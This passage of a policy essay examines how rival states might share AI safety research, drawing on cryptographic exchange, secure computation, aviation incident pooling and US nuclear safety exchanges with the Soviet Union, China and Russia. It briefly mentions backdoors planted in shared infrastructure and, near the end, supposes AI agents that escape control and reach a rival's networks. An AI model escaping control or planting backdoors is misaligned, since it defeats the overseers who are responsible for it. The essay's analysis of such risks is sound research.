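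But N has not read either file. B can prove mathematically that its locked key is the right one, but this doesn't show that the accident report is any good. Asokan and colleagues mention a suggestion that an independent authority certify the quality of the data beforehand. N could do this itself by reading each file, encrypting it and signing the encrypted version, but it would then see everything. If N waits until there is a dispute, B may already have read A's file by the time N finds that B's is rubbish. In commerce, N could then cancel a payment or provide evidence for a lawsuit. But a state can't make its rival forget a test method, and no court will order the rival to hand over a better report.

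After step 2, each state also holds a locked copy of the other's secret. Anyone who later steals N's private key can help either state open its copy, so N has to protect the key for as long as the files remain sensitive, even if N never takes part in the exchange.

The method also favors the less patient side. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues prove in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair and timely method of this type, a player who delays calling the third party gives the opponent an advantage. Suppose A sends its locked file and waits a month. B can spend that month finding out whether its own researchers can produce the same test, and complete the swap only if they fail. A should therefore decide in advance how long it will wait before asking N to cancel.

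### Learning an answer without seeing the data

A and B may sometimes want to know only how many accidents of a certain kind have happened, or whether a system passes a test. They don't need each other's files for that. Secure computation lets several parties work out an agreed answer from private data while revealing only the answer.

Suppose states A, B and C have had 7, 5 and 4 accidents of one kind. Each splits its number into three pieces that add up to it and sends one piece to each of three computers:

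| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's pieces | 20 | −31 | 18 | 7 |
| B's pieces | −14 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| C's pieces | 3 | 12 | −11 | 4 |
| Sum | 9 | −10 | 17 | 16 |

Each computer publishes its sum, and the three sums give the total of 16. No single computer learns any state's number, because the pieces are random. Beaver's *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* shows that similar methods can compute any function of private data as long as fewer than half the computers cheat, so a group of three can tolerate one cheat. If A runs one computer, B another and a neutral body the third, neither rival can cheat alone, but the neutral body and either rival could cheat together. With only two computers, the method cannot tolerate any cheating. Other methods keep two parties' data private, but Cleve's result still applies, so one party may learn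 the answer and then stop before the other learns it.

The answer can reveal private numbers. Since the total is 16 and A's own number is 7, A can work out that the others have had 9 accidents between them. If C dropped out, A would learn B's number exactly. Two rivals who share a total therefore can't hide their numbers from each other unless others join them. They would do better to ask a less revealing question, such as whether they have had more than ten accidents between them.

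In AI evaluation, the goal is for B to test A's system without A revealing the system or B revealing the test. Full secure computation can achieve this, but it is slow. "PUMA: Secure Inference of LLaMA-7B in Five Minutes" (2023) reports that a method that splits the work among three computers took about five minutes to produce one token, or fragment of a word, from a language model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a test that needs a million tokens would take more than nine years, and even with a hundredfold improvement it would take about five weeks.

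In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues instead used cryptographic proofs to show that a hidden model had achieved a certain score. The proofs protect the model but not the test, because whoever runs the model has to see the questions and could train it to answer them.

A third approach uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that runs an agreed program and hides the data even from the chip's owner. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, tried this with the British government's AI institute and the developer Anthropic, using a small model as a stand-in for a real one. Enclaves are much faster, but both sides have to trust the company that designed the chip. American companies design most of the suitable chips, and Beijing would probably not regard those companies as neutral. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and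 colleagues, 2025) also warns that a participant could hide a backdoor in infrastructure the two sides build together.

### International organisations as vaults

Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that governments will often share secrets with an outsider that can keep them. Political scientists usually praise international organisations for spreading information. In an early draft of the book, Carnegie and Carson compare that role to a conveyor belt and argue that sensitive information needs an organisation that works like a bank vault instead.

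A state with evidence that another government has broken international rules can gain by exposing it, but publication may reveal how the state got the evidence. When Germany released drone photographs from the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders learned what was visible from the air, and their forces went back to destroy mass graves. After the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, an internal review found that the publicity had damaged the country's ability to collect intelligence. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but did not disclose them. Removing the sensitive details before publication is seldom enough, because other governments then have little reason to believe the rest.

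An organisation with what Carnegie and Carson call a confidentiality system can receive the evidence, check it and publish only its conclusion. Their leading example is the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. American officials at first withheld intelligence from the tribunal. After it adopted stronger protections, including more closed hearings, they provided material that helped it indict senior figures such as the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević. Carnegie and Carson's count suggests that almost half of international organisations have some procedure for protecting sensitive information. The International Monetary Fund, for example, has three levels of secrecy for documents about banks. Carnegie and Carson also examine trade disputes, nuclear proliferation and foreign investment, using interviews, archives and statistical tests.

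The Yugoslav case is consistent with their argument but doesn't prove it. The tribunal indicted Milošević in May 1999, while NATO was bombing his country, and by then Washington had a stronger political reason to help the tribunal, whatever its rules were.

Safety research also differs from this kind of evidence because a state benefits from reporting another's crime but exposes only itself by reporting its own AI accident. A vault lowers c, the cost of disclosure, but the state still needs a reason to disclose. The simplest incentive would be to let only contributors see the pooled findings. Carnegie and Carson add that a vault can't stop governments from being selective about what they put in it. A state could report the accidents that make a rival's methods look dangerous and leave out those that reflect badly on its own.

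### How airlines pool their near misses

Aviation shows how competitors can report their own failures. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake a few weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a scheme for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could punish them. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which had no power over pilots, began collecting the reports and removing the names.

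A larger programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, began in 2007. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, operates it for the FAA. Dozens of airlines supply data from flight recorders and voluntary reports from their staff. The recorders show what an aircraft did, such as its landing speed, and the reports help to explain why. MITRE's analysts combine these with other records, such as radar tracks, and remove anything that identifies an airline or crew. A board of FAA and industry representatives decides what the analysts study.

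An airline can compare its rate of unstable landings, for instance, with the rate for all the airlines combined, but it can't look up a particular competitor's rate. The FAA agrees not to use the data to punish those who supply it. One early study found clusters of ground-proximity warnings over high terrain in northern California, and the FAA changed flight procedures there.

The secrecy also makes the data less useful. In 2013 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation criticised the FAA for giving its own field inspectors little access to the programme's data. Wider access would have helped them find problems but might have discouraged airlines from contributing. Regulators may also fail to act on the data they have. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found that records available to the FAA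 had shown thousands of close encounters in the area over several years.

Two rival states would find this harder to copy than a group of AI companies would. The airlines share a regulator, and one airline's crash can scare passengers away from all of them. There are also enough airlines that a report is hard to trace to any one of them. If only the United States and China reported to a pool, each could subtract its own reports and know that the rest came from the other. A pool that took reports directly from many companies in many countries would better conceal who sent each one, though a description of an unusual accident might still identify the system involved.

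### Candidates for AI

None of the four bodies that people most often suggest as go-betweens for AI has a mandate to hold or check states' secret research.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the clearest example of a message carrier. Since 2023 they have brought together senior scientists from China and Western countries to discuss the dangers of advanced AI and publish joint statements. The Safe AI Forum convenes the meetings. Bucknall and colleagues, some of whom work there, cite the statements as examples of high-level calls for cooperation. The scientists attend as individuals, so they can talk when their governments won't, but they can't commit those governments to anything or hand over government material.

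Singapore also carries messages, backed by a government on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. In 2025 it hosted a conference at which researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere drew up a shared list of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus. It also takes part in joint testing by government AI institutes, which gives it some of the skill needed for checking. It looks like the most promising place for a trial of holding two files, since that requires a secure building and a reliable host more than a treaty. However, it is a small country that depends on trade with both powers, and either could put pressure on it.

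The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assesses published research on what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm. Experts nominated by about thirty countries and several international bodies advise on it. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report pools research in a sense, but its sources are public, so there are no secrets to protect. It shows that an international group can agree on what the evidence means, which a body that checks research would also have to do.

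The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty members serve as individuals and produce an annual summary of research, so its work resembles that of Bengio's group. As a UN body, it has broader political authority than that group, but the United States voted against appointing its members in early 2026. The panel can still publish good science despite this opposition, but it would struggle to persuade the United States to deposit secrets with it.

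### What an intermediary can't fix

An intermediary that holds two files until both arrive stops one state from taking without giving, but it doesn't make their gains equal. In the unequal exchange described earlier, A would still refuse at any k above 0.5. The intermediary could help the states find a fairer rate by asking each in confidence how much it values the other's item, but each would still have the same reason to understate that value.

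Leaks are a more familiar danger. Suppose that a state loses 1 from each disclosure it makes through an intermediary, and another 10 if the intermediary leaks it. With b = 3 and δ = 0.9, repeated sharing can survive a leak rate of up to 17 per cent per item at k = 0. The limit falls to 12 per cent at k = 1 and 7.5 per cent at k = 2, so more bitter rivals need a more secure intermediary. Because these rates apply to each item separately, an intermediary with a 5 per cent chance of leaking each item has a 46 per cent chance of leaking at least one out of twelve.

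One side may also take control of the intermediary without the other noticing. Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments during and after the Cold War. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of the machines so that they could read customers' messages. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. Given this history, a rival has good reason to want more assurance than an intermediary's location in a neutral country. Pagnia and colleagues note that users can trust an intermediary only if they know what procedure it follows, which for a computer system means inspecting its code and securing its hardware. Few users can do this themselves, so they end up trusting the experts who do it for them. Two states could each send their own experts. They could also split the work between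 two bodies, so that the one holding the files can't read them and the one checking them doesn't know which state they came from.

Finding people competent to check the research may be the hardest part. Most of those who could tell a valuable new safety method from a worthless one work for leading AI developers or recently did, and most of those developers are American or Chinese. If the intermediary hires them, each state will worry about their loyalties and what information they will take with them when they leave. If it hires only outsiders, it may miss too many worthless files to deter either side from submitting them. Two rivals might therefore begin with material that an intermediary can check by running it, such as a test for a particular fault, which its staff can try on their own system after planting that fault in it.

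## What happened when nuclear rivals exchanged safety knowledge

American nuclear weapons experts have shared safety knowledge with the Soviet Union, China and Russia, and have sometimes refused to. The governments rarely kept to a single design for these exchanges. The United States gave some knowledge away, traded some of it test for test, and later paid for much of the joint work. The record is therefore only a loose test of the designs, but it shows what rivals were willing to share, on what terms and for how long.

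### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops people from arming a nuclear weapon without authority. American officials first wanted these locks because of their allies. By 1960 the United States had sent thousands of nuclear weapons to Europe, some of them for aircraft with allied pilots. Members of Congress who toured the bases late that year found a lone American sentry guarding some of these aircraft. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published documents on officials' worries, which included "an ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President Kennedy held up further deliveries until there were plans to install locks. His *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying the locks for every nuclear weapon it had sent or would send to NATO commands, for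 both American and allied forces.

The early locks were simple. One type was an electromechanical switch that opened with a single four-digit code. A competent weapons engineer who heard about the idea could probably have built something similar without seeing a drawing.

John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. At the 1963 Pugwash meeting, Americans explained them directly to Soviet scientists. Washington hoped that Moscow would take comparable steps but did not make the disclosure conditional on them. The Americans did not divide the information into stages, and Pugwash served only as a channel for it. The disclosure resembled an opening move in GRIT, except that Washington had not announced a series of further steps.

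Accounts differ on how much the Americans shared. Some say they handed over designs, but the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, drawing on archival research in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), concludes that they shared the general concept. The difference matters because a design might have helped Soviet engineers bypass the lock on a captured American weapon, while the concept alone would have been of little use for that.

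The numerical model helps explain why Washington gave the idea away. Suppose safer Soviet weapons are worth 2 to each side, since an accidental launch could hurt both, and the United States loses c by disclosing the idea. The United States then has a net gain of 2 − c and ends up c behind, so its utility is 2 − c − kc. It should share at any k up to 2/c − 1. If c is 1, the limit is 1, as in the earlier example of accidents that spill over. If c is only 0.1, the limit is 19, so even a very bitter rival should share the idea.

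The disclosure may also have helped the United States whatever Moscow did next. Soviet leaders feared that West Germany would get control of nuclear weapons, and learning that only the Americans held the codes gave them a reason to worry less.

It is much harder to say whether the gift changed Soviet practice. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union relied mainly on storing warheads apart from their missiles and guarding them closely. It later introduced locking devices, but its engineers could have thought of them without American help. The United States had set no conditions and had no right to inspect, so it could not easily find out.

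Inspection might not have settled the matter either, because a country could install the locks and leave them open. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, later wrote that the Air Force had for years set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. If Americans could disagree about their own codes, Soviet officials had little chance of knowing how seriously American officials took the locks they were recommending.

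### Measuring each other's explosions

A quarter-century later, the two rivals let each other's scientists near their test sites. They were arguing over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they had signed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons (150,000 tons of TNT). The United States had not ratified it, and American officials said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

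Much of this dispute was about how the rock under each country's test site affected seismic readings. Analysts estimate a bomb's power from how much the ground shakes at distant seismometers. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada would make Soviet explosions look larger than they were. To correct the formula, the Americans needed measurements from near the Soviet site.

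Private scientists arranged an exchange before the governments did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for scientists to set up three seismic stations near each country's test site. American seismologists began recording in Kazakhstan that July. This was a matched exchange, with the same kind of access on each side.

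The timing also suited Moscow. The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests in August 1985, so the American instruments had no Soviet explosions to measure, and their presence gave the suspension some welcome publicity. After Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch their instruments off during tests. They still learned a good deal from earthquakes and from conventional explosions that the Soviet side set off for them. The ground in Kazakhstan was quiet and carried high-frequency waves well, so nearby instruments could detect much smaller explosions than many experts had expected.

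The environmental group campaigned for a complete ban on testing, which the Reagan administration opposed, so it was not a neutral intermediary. Its independence allowed it to sign an agreement that the US government would not have signed, but the government still controlled the visas. American officials put conditions on visits by Soviet scientists, and the work in the United States started more slowly. A private body can start a matched exchange, but it may be unable to ensure that its own country's half takes place.

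The governments then arranged an exchange of their own, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Each side favoured a different way of measuring a test. The Americans wanted to lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable gets shorter shows how powerful the explosion was. The Soviet side preferred seismology, which needs much less access. They agreed to try both methods on the same explosions:

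1. In January 1988 teams from each country visited the other's test site.
2. At the end of May the two governments signed an agreement on the details.
3. On 17 August the United States set off a bomb in Nevada while a Soviet team took its own measurements beside the Americans.
4. On 14 September the Soviet Union set off one in Kazakhstan, with an American team doing the same.
5. The two sides exchanged seismic records of both explosions, along with data on five earlier tests each.

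Published estimates of the Soviet explosion, some from cables and some from seismology, ranged from roughly 110 to 125 kilotons. Seismology therefore gave much the same answer as the more intrusive cable method once analysts had good local data. In 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty finally came into force that December. Pregenzer (2011), in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations*, claims that technical cooperation has played a critical role in all major arms control and nonproliferation agreements. That is a sweeping claim, and she worked at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory that took part in much of this cooperation, but the sequence of events supports her in the case of this treaty.

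The design avoided most of the usual trouble with matching. Each side gave access to one test and received access to one, so nobody had to work out how much different contributions were worth. The United States opened its site first, but it had given only one more test than it had received, and only for four weeks. The two sides also made a useful trade over methods, in which Moscow let the Americans try their cable and Washington let Moscow's preferred method compete with it.

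The American visitors may well have learned more than their Soviet counterparts, because the Soviet site had been the more secret of the two. But Soviet officials had a reason to accept this, since they wanted to answer the charge of cheating.

The experiment could also have exposed too much, because a cable so close to a bomb can pick up electrical signals that reveal something about the bomb's design. The host therefore needed to examine the visitors' equipment and limit what it could record. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem of inspections that reveal more than compliance, and here engineers managed to keep it small.

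The exchange ended because it had achieved its purpose, but the participants stayed in touch. Weapons scientists who had spent their careers studying one another from a distance had worked side by side for weeks. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, later traced the laboratories' cooperation with Russia to these meetings.

### Nine trips to China

Direct contact between American and Chinese weapons scientists began in 1990, a year after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square and the United States cut off military sales. Danny Stillman, who ran the intelligence division at Los Alamos, went to China at Chinese invitation. Americans had made nine trips by 1999 and seen weapons laboratories and a test site that few foreigners had entered. Chinese weapons scientists made a return visit in 1994.

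This was a lab-to-lab exchange, in which the two states' laboratories had direct technical contact. In the mid-1990s the governments set up an official programme for it, which focused on tasks such as guarding and tracking nuclear material. In 1998 the laboratories demonstrated equipment for this work in Beijing. The exchange had no neutral intermediary, and no condition had to be met before the next visit.

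No one insisted on equal numbers of visits. The Americans made nine trips to China and the Chinese made one early return visit, which would have been very uneven by the standards of the academies' exchanges. The Americans got a close view of an arsenal they had mostly studied through satellites and spies. The Chinese hosts may have wanted them to have it, because a state with few weapons has an interest in convincing a stronger rival that they work.

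Chinese scientists also asked for help with permissive action links in return, but the United States never granted the request. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the Clinton administration had feared teaching China too much about American weapons. It had a stronger case for refusing than Kennedy's officials would have had, because by the 1990s an American lock was no longer a simple switch. Engineers had built it deep into the weapon, with limits on the number of wrong codes and parts that would disable the bomb if someone tampered with it. Explaining how such a lock resists tampering would mean revealing a good deal about the bomb's design.

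The contacts ended after the Cox Report. A committee of the House of Representatives, led by the Republican Christopher Cox, published the unclassified version in May 1999. The report accused China of stealing design information about American nuclear warheads over many years, partly through scientific visits. The committee's Democrats also voted for it. Scholars at Stanford later criticised the report for factual errors and for conclusions that went beyond the evidence. In their own assessment in April 1999, the American intelligence agencies had concluded that China had obtained secret information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons programme, but they could not determine how much it had taken.

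Even a partly mistaken accusation can end an exchange like this. The laboratories' gains were modest and hard to show to the public, and critics feared an enormous loss. American aircraft had also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that month, by mistake according to Washington, so Beijing had little wish to rescue the programme.

Cooperation later resumed in safer, civilian areas. Pregenzer describes a joint demonstration in Beijing in 2005, better protection for seven sites holding radioactive sources near Olympic venues in 2008, and a 2011 agreement to build a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. She proposed extending cooperation to the security of nuclear weapons, starting with an exchange of good practice.

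The United States and China also converted research reactors that China had supplied to other states, so that they no longer needed fuel suitable for a bomb. The United States paid $1.7 million and built a test facility in China, and China paid to convert the reactors (Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress, *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, 2020). Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency helped. The teams converted Ghana's reactor in 2017 and Nigeria's in 2018. In Nigeria's reactor, the share of the fissile isotope in the uranium fell from 90 to 13 per cent. It probably helped that neither the United States nor China had to reveal anything about its own weapons and that both would suffer if terrorists stole such fuel.

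The suspicion that ended the programme persisted long afterwards. In the Stanley Foundation's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation*, a summary of a 2014 conference, Nickolas Roth lists past American accusations of spying among the obstacles to cooperation. Chinese officials were also uneasy about American visits to sensitive sites. Universities and private organisations kept some contacts going. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford's work with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020, which built on older relationships between the two countries' scientists. In July 2026 experts from both countries met at the training centre outside Beijing. The American non-profit NTI (2026), one of the hosts, writes that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security.

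### Warhead safety with Russia

American and Russian laboratories went much further. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, American officials' greatest worry changed from a deliberate attack to unpaid weapons scientists and poorly guarded bomb material. In February 1992 the directors of the main American and Russian weapons laboratories visited one another. Their scientists first worked together on basic physics, including experiments on very strong magnetic fields, then moved on to more sensitive work.

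In December 1994 the United States and Russia signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement. Pregenzer lists projects on warhead safety in storage, accident response, the ageing of high explosives, seals that reveal tampering, and ways to confirm that a warhead is real or that its owner has dismantled it. These projects dealt much more directly with the weapons than anything the United States did with China.

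One project shows how the laboratories protected their secrets while working together. Engineers at a Russian institute for automatic systems used only Russian technology to build equipment for monitoring and counting warheads, along with a place to test it under conditions like those of storage and transport. They then evaluated the design and the test results with experts from Sandia. Russia did not have to put American electronics, which might have contained a hidden transmitter, next to its warheads. The Americans learned enough about the Russian system to judge whether a future treaty could rely on it, without handing over equipment of their own. In an earlier series of trials, Sandia and another Russian laboratory had set up storage monitoring in both countries and exchanged the data.

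Sources disagree about when this exchange ended, partly because the legal agreement expired before the work stopped. Ding's case runs from 1994 to 2007. Pregenzer writes that the agreement was extended in 2000 and expired in 2005, and that the monitoring project ended in December 2008, shortly before a planned test of the whole system.

The exchange was conditional, but hardly tit-for-tat. Alongside the warhead projects, the United States paid for a much larger effort to secure Russian nuclear sites, and it often insisted on visiting them to check that the work had been done as agreed. In effect, American money depended on these visits, much as the next tranche of research would depend on checks in a staged exchange. Russian officials never liked the visits. Some experts at the 2014 conference thought they might have been easier to accept if Russians had been given similar access to American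 sites.

Money also changed how the scientists worked. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Technical Cooperation* (2005), part of a report by a joint American and Russian committee, contrasts a creative burst in the early 1990s with the programmes that followed. American scientists complained that they had become project managers, and some found the work "numbingly bureaucratic". Russian scientists had little say in choosing or later changing projects. Turnover among the Americans was high, so the programmes kept losing experience. The committee wanted scientists from both sides to set the agenda as equals, and both governments to contribute resources.

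The broader agreement behind US-Russian nuclear security work expired in 2013, and its narrower replacement left out the Russian defence ministry, which ended joint work on protecting warheads. After the conflict in Ukraine began in 2014, Russia's state nuclear company declined new projects. Roth attributes the breakdown to the political quarrel and to long-standing Russian resentment of an unequal arrangement. Experts at the Russian sites kept supporting cooperation after their political leaders stopped.

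### Ding's explanation: know-how and earlier contact

Ding asks why the United States shares nuclear safety technology with some rivals and not others. His answer begins with the technology's complexity. If the technology is simple, a general description is enough, so the giver can announce the idea, as McNaughton did, without revealing details or knowing much about the receiver.

Complex technology also requires tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn by working together and that documents do not convey. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, gave the standard example in the 1970s. He studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser and found that none had succeeded from written descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

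A complex lock raises the same difficulty because it has to suit the particular weapon, so the two sides' engineers must discuss how that weapon works. According to Ding, they will do this, and their governments will let them, only if earlier technical contact has built enough trust. The engineers also learn from that contact what the other side already knows, and so which details they can discuss without giving anything away.

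He compares four American decisions. The fourth, on Pakistan, followed that country's nuclear tests of 1998.

| Receiver | Technology at stake | Earlier contact between weapons scientists | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple lock | Very little | Shared the idea |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex lock | Some | Withheld the lock |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex warhead safety methods | A great deal | Shared |
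| Pakistan, after 1998 | Complex lock | Very little | Withheld the lock, gave other security help |

The model can represent his argument with some illustrative figures. As before, suppose safer weapons in B are worth 2 to each state if B can make full use of A's help. Suppose too that documents on a complex lock deliver only 40 per cent of this benefit, while documents and joint work together deliver 90 per cent.

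| What A shares | Benefit to each state | Cost to A | Highest k at which A shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of a simple lock | 2 | 0.1 | 19 |
| Documents on a complex lock | 0.8 | 1 | None |
| Documents and joint work | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| The same, with more exposure of A's weapons | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

Documents alone are not worth sharing even at k = 0, because B cannot do enough with them. Joint work can make the exchange worthwhile, but as the last row shows, engineers who work together closely enough to pass on know-how may also pass on things they meant to keep secret. Earlier contact helps only if it raises the benefit more than it raises the exposure.

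The order of events in the Russian case fits Ding's account. Weapons scientists met at the test sites in 1988, their directors exchanged visits in 1992, and they did basic physics together. The governments agreed to work on warhead safety only after that. The Chinese case is less clear, because American and Chinese scientists also had contact and, by the mid-1990s, an official programme. Ding can reply that this contact was far more limited than the contact with Russia and had only just begun when China wanted the locks. But he then needs to say how much contact is enough, because otherwise any refusal can count as evidence that there had been too little.

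### Rivalry, politics and a changed Russia

The results were almost the reverse of what rivalry alone would predict. In 1962, the United States gave the idea of the lock to the Soviet Union, its most dangerous rival. It gave nothing to China in the 1990s, when China had about twenty missiles that could reach the United States and the United States had some ten thousand nuclear warheads. Pakistan was not a rival for America's position in the world.

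This counts against Grieco's verbal rule that a state refuses whenever its partner gains more. It is much weaker evidence against his formula, because a state can lose so little by sharing a simple idea that it shares even when k is very high. A version of the relative-gains argument that looks at each item separately, as Powell's approach suggests, fits the evidence better still. Explaining a modern lock could have improved Chinese weapons or exposed weaknesses in American ones, which is roughly the fear Sanger and Broad reported.

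Ding's cases make it difficult to tell whether the United States refused to share complex locks because it could not convey the technology without close contact, as he argues, or because it feared revealing too much about its bombs. The locks that required tacit knowledge were also the ones whose details revealed most about a bomb. A better test would be a technology that is hard to teach but reveals little, or the reverse, but none of Ding's four cases fits either description.

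Domestic politics explains the end of the Chinese programme better than it explains the refusal to share the locks. The Cox Report appeared during a long fight between a Republican Congress and President Clinton, and it made contact with Chinese weapons scientists very hard to defend. But the administration had turned down the request for the locks years earlier, before the committee that wrote the report existed. Domestic politics could still have mattered then, because few officials would have wanted to explain to Congress why they were helping China's nuclear forces so soon after 1989. The work with Russia also had critics in Congress, but it continued for more than a decade.

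Sharing locks with Pakistan also raised a legal problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help any other state, including Pakistan, acquire nuclear weapons or control over them. American lawyers could argue about whether a safety lock counted as such help. The problem did not arise with China or Russia, which the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, or in 1963, before the treaty existed. Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. The United States gave Pakistan other equipment and training, and Pakistan developed its own locks. Ding's theory predicts that the United States would withhold its locks, but the treaty and the mutual suspicion could also explain this, so the case adds little evidence for his theory.

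The most serious alternative explanation is that relations with Russia had changed. After 1991 Russia was poor, its government wanted good relations with the West, and both countries feared that terrorists would get bomb material. In the model, k had fallen and the value of a safer Russian arsenal had risen. Either change would have made sharing easier even if the scientists had never met. Their contact was also partly a result of better relations, since the 1988 experiment would probably not have taken place without Gorbachev. Better relations may therefore have led to both the scientific contact and the later sharing.

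The Russian case is still a useful example of how a transfer works once two governments have decided to allow one. The scientists knew each other, began with harmless physics and evaluated the results jointly, and the side that would use the equipment built it. These conditions seem to have allowed more detailed work than any exchange of documents could have. However, the case is not evidence that governments still in hostile competition would have allowed such a transfer.

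None of the cases Ding compares involves complex technology, long contact and a hostile relationship all at once. Such a case would best separate his explanation from the political one. The closest example comes from after the period his Russian case covers. By 2014, American and Russian nuclear experts had worked together for more than twenty years and many wanted to continue, but most of the cooperation stopped when relations between their governments broke down.

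## Which AI safety material suits which kind of exchange

The United States shared the idea of a lock for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union but refused to give China the lock itself. Types of AI safety research differ at least as much as that idea and that lock. They include warnings about runaway software, test questions and recipes for training a model, and a state would lose something different by giving each to a rival.

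### Four risks and four research areas

Bucknall and colleagues tried to work out which areas of safety research rivals could work on together at the least risk. They considered four things that might go wrong:

- The work might advance what AI systems everywhere can do, including harmful things.
- It might help the rival's AI in particular to catch up.
- It might expose other national secrets, such as the weak points of a country's computer networks.
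- It might give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They applied these risks to four areas in which cooperation had begun or had prominent supporters. Verification research looks for ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are written rules and good practices, including common definitions. Infrastructure is shared software or computers for safety research. Evaluations measure what a system can do and how safely it behaves.

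| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

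"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though it doesn't advise against cooperation on the other two.

Verification is well suited to exchange because it mostly confirms claims a developer has already made, and the two sides can agree in advance which claims to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The remaining risks are that inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, or that a state might build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Protocols are even better suited to exchange because their contents are already common knowledge.

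Evaluations are less suited to exchange because a good test often includes a way to get the best performance out of a system. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to create that ability a way to measure progress.

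Bucknall and colleagues reached these ratings by reasoning through each risk in each area, drawing on game theory and the history of cooperation over other technologies. They did not survey officials or check whether real projects had leaked anything. All 22 of them list affiliations in Europe or North America, and a Chinese official might disagree with some of the ratings. For example, the official might see much more risk in a verification method that relies on chips designed in California.

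Bucknall and colleagues also rated only the risk of each area and left the benefits for later work. Protocols are safe to share because they contain little that is new, but this also limits what a state can learn from them. In the numerical model, c is close to zero for a protocol, but b, its worth to the receiver, may be too. Some protocols are still valuable because other exchanges depend on them. For example, two governments can't warn each other about AI incidents very well until they agree on what an incident is.

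The areas are also too broad to serve as units of exchange. A test of whether a model gives biased answers and a test of whether it helps with biological weapons both count as evaluations, but a state could publish the first and would guard the second closely.

### Sorting the items themselves

Tit-for-tat needs items that a state can withhold without hurting itself and that its rival can't easily get elsewhere. Matched disclosure needs items whose value both sides can judge. Gates and intermediaries can catch worthless files only if somebody can test the material. Tranches need material that can be split into independently useful parts.

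Before choosing a design, a state should ask whether it wants anything in return at all. Suppose that, besides its usual c and b, a disclosure reduces a shared danger by an amount worth s to each side. Giving it away then changes the giver's utility by

s − c − k(b + c)

The giver gains from an unreturned gift as long as k is no higher than (s − c)/(b + c).

**Incident alerts.** Suppose some of A's AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) have escaped control and may reach B's networks. If A sends a full account of the failure, s might be 2 and c 1.5, because the account exposes a fault in A's systems. With b at zero, A should send it only if k is at most 0.33. If A sends a short warning instead, s might fall to 1.5 and c to 0.2, and A should send it if k is at most 6.5. Even bitter rivals should therefore exchange short warnings, and they can bargain over the full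 account later.

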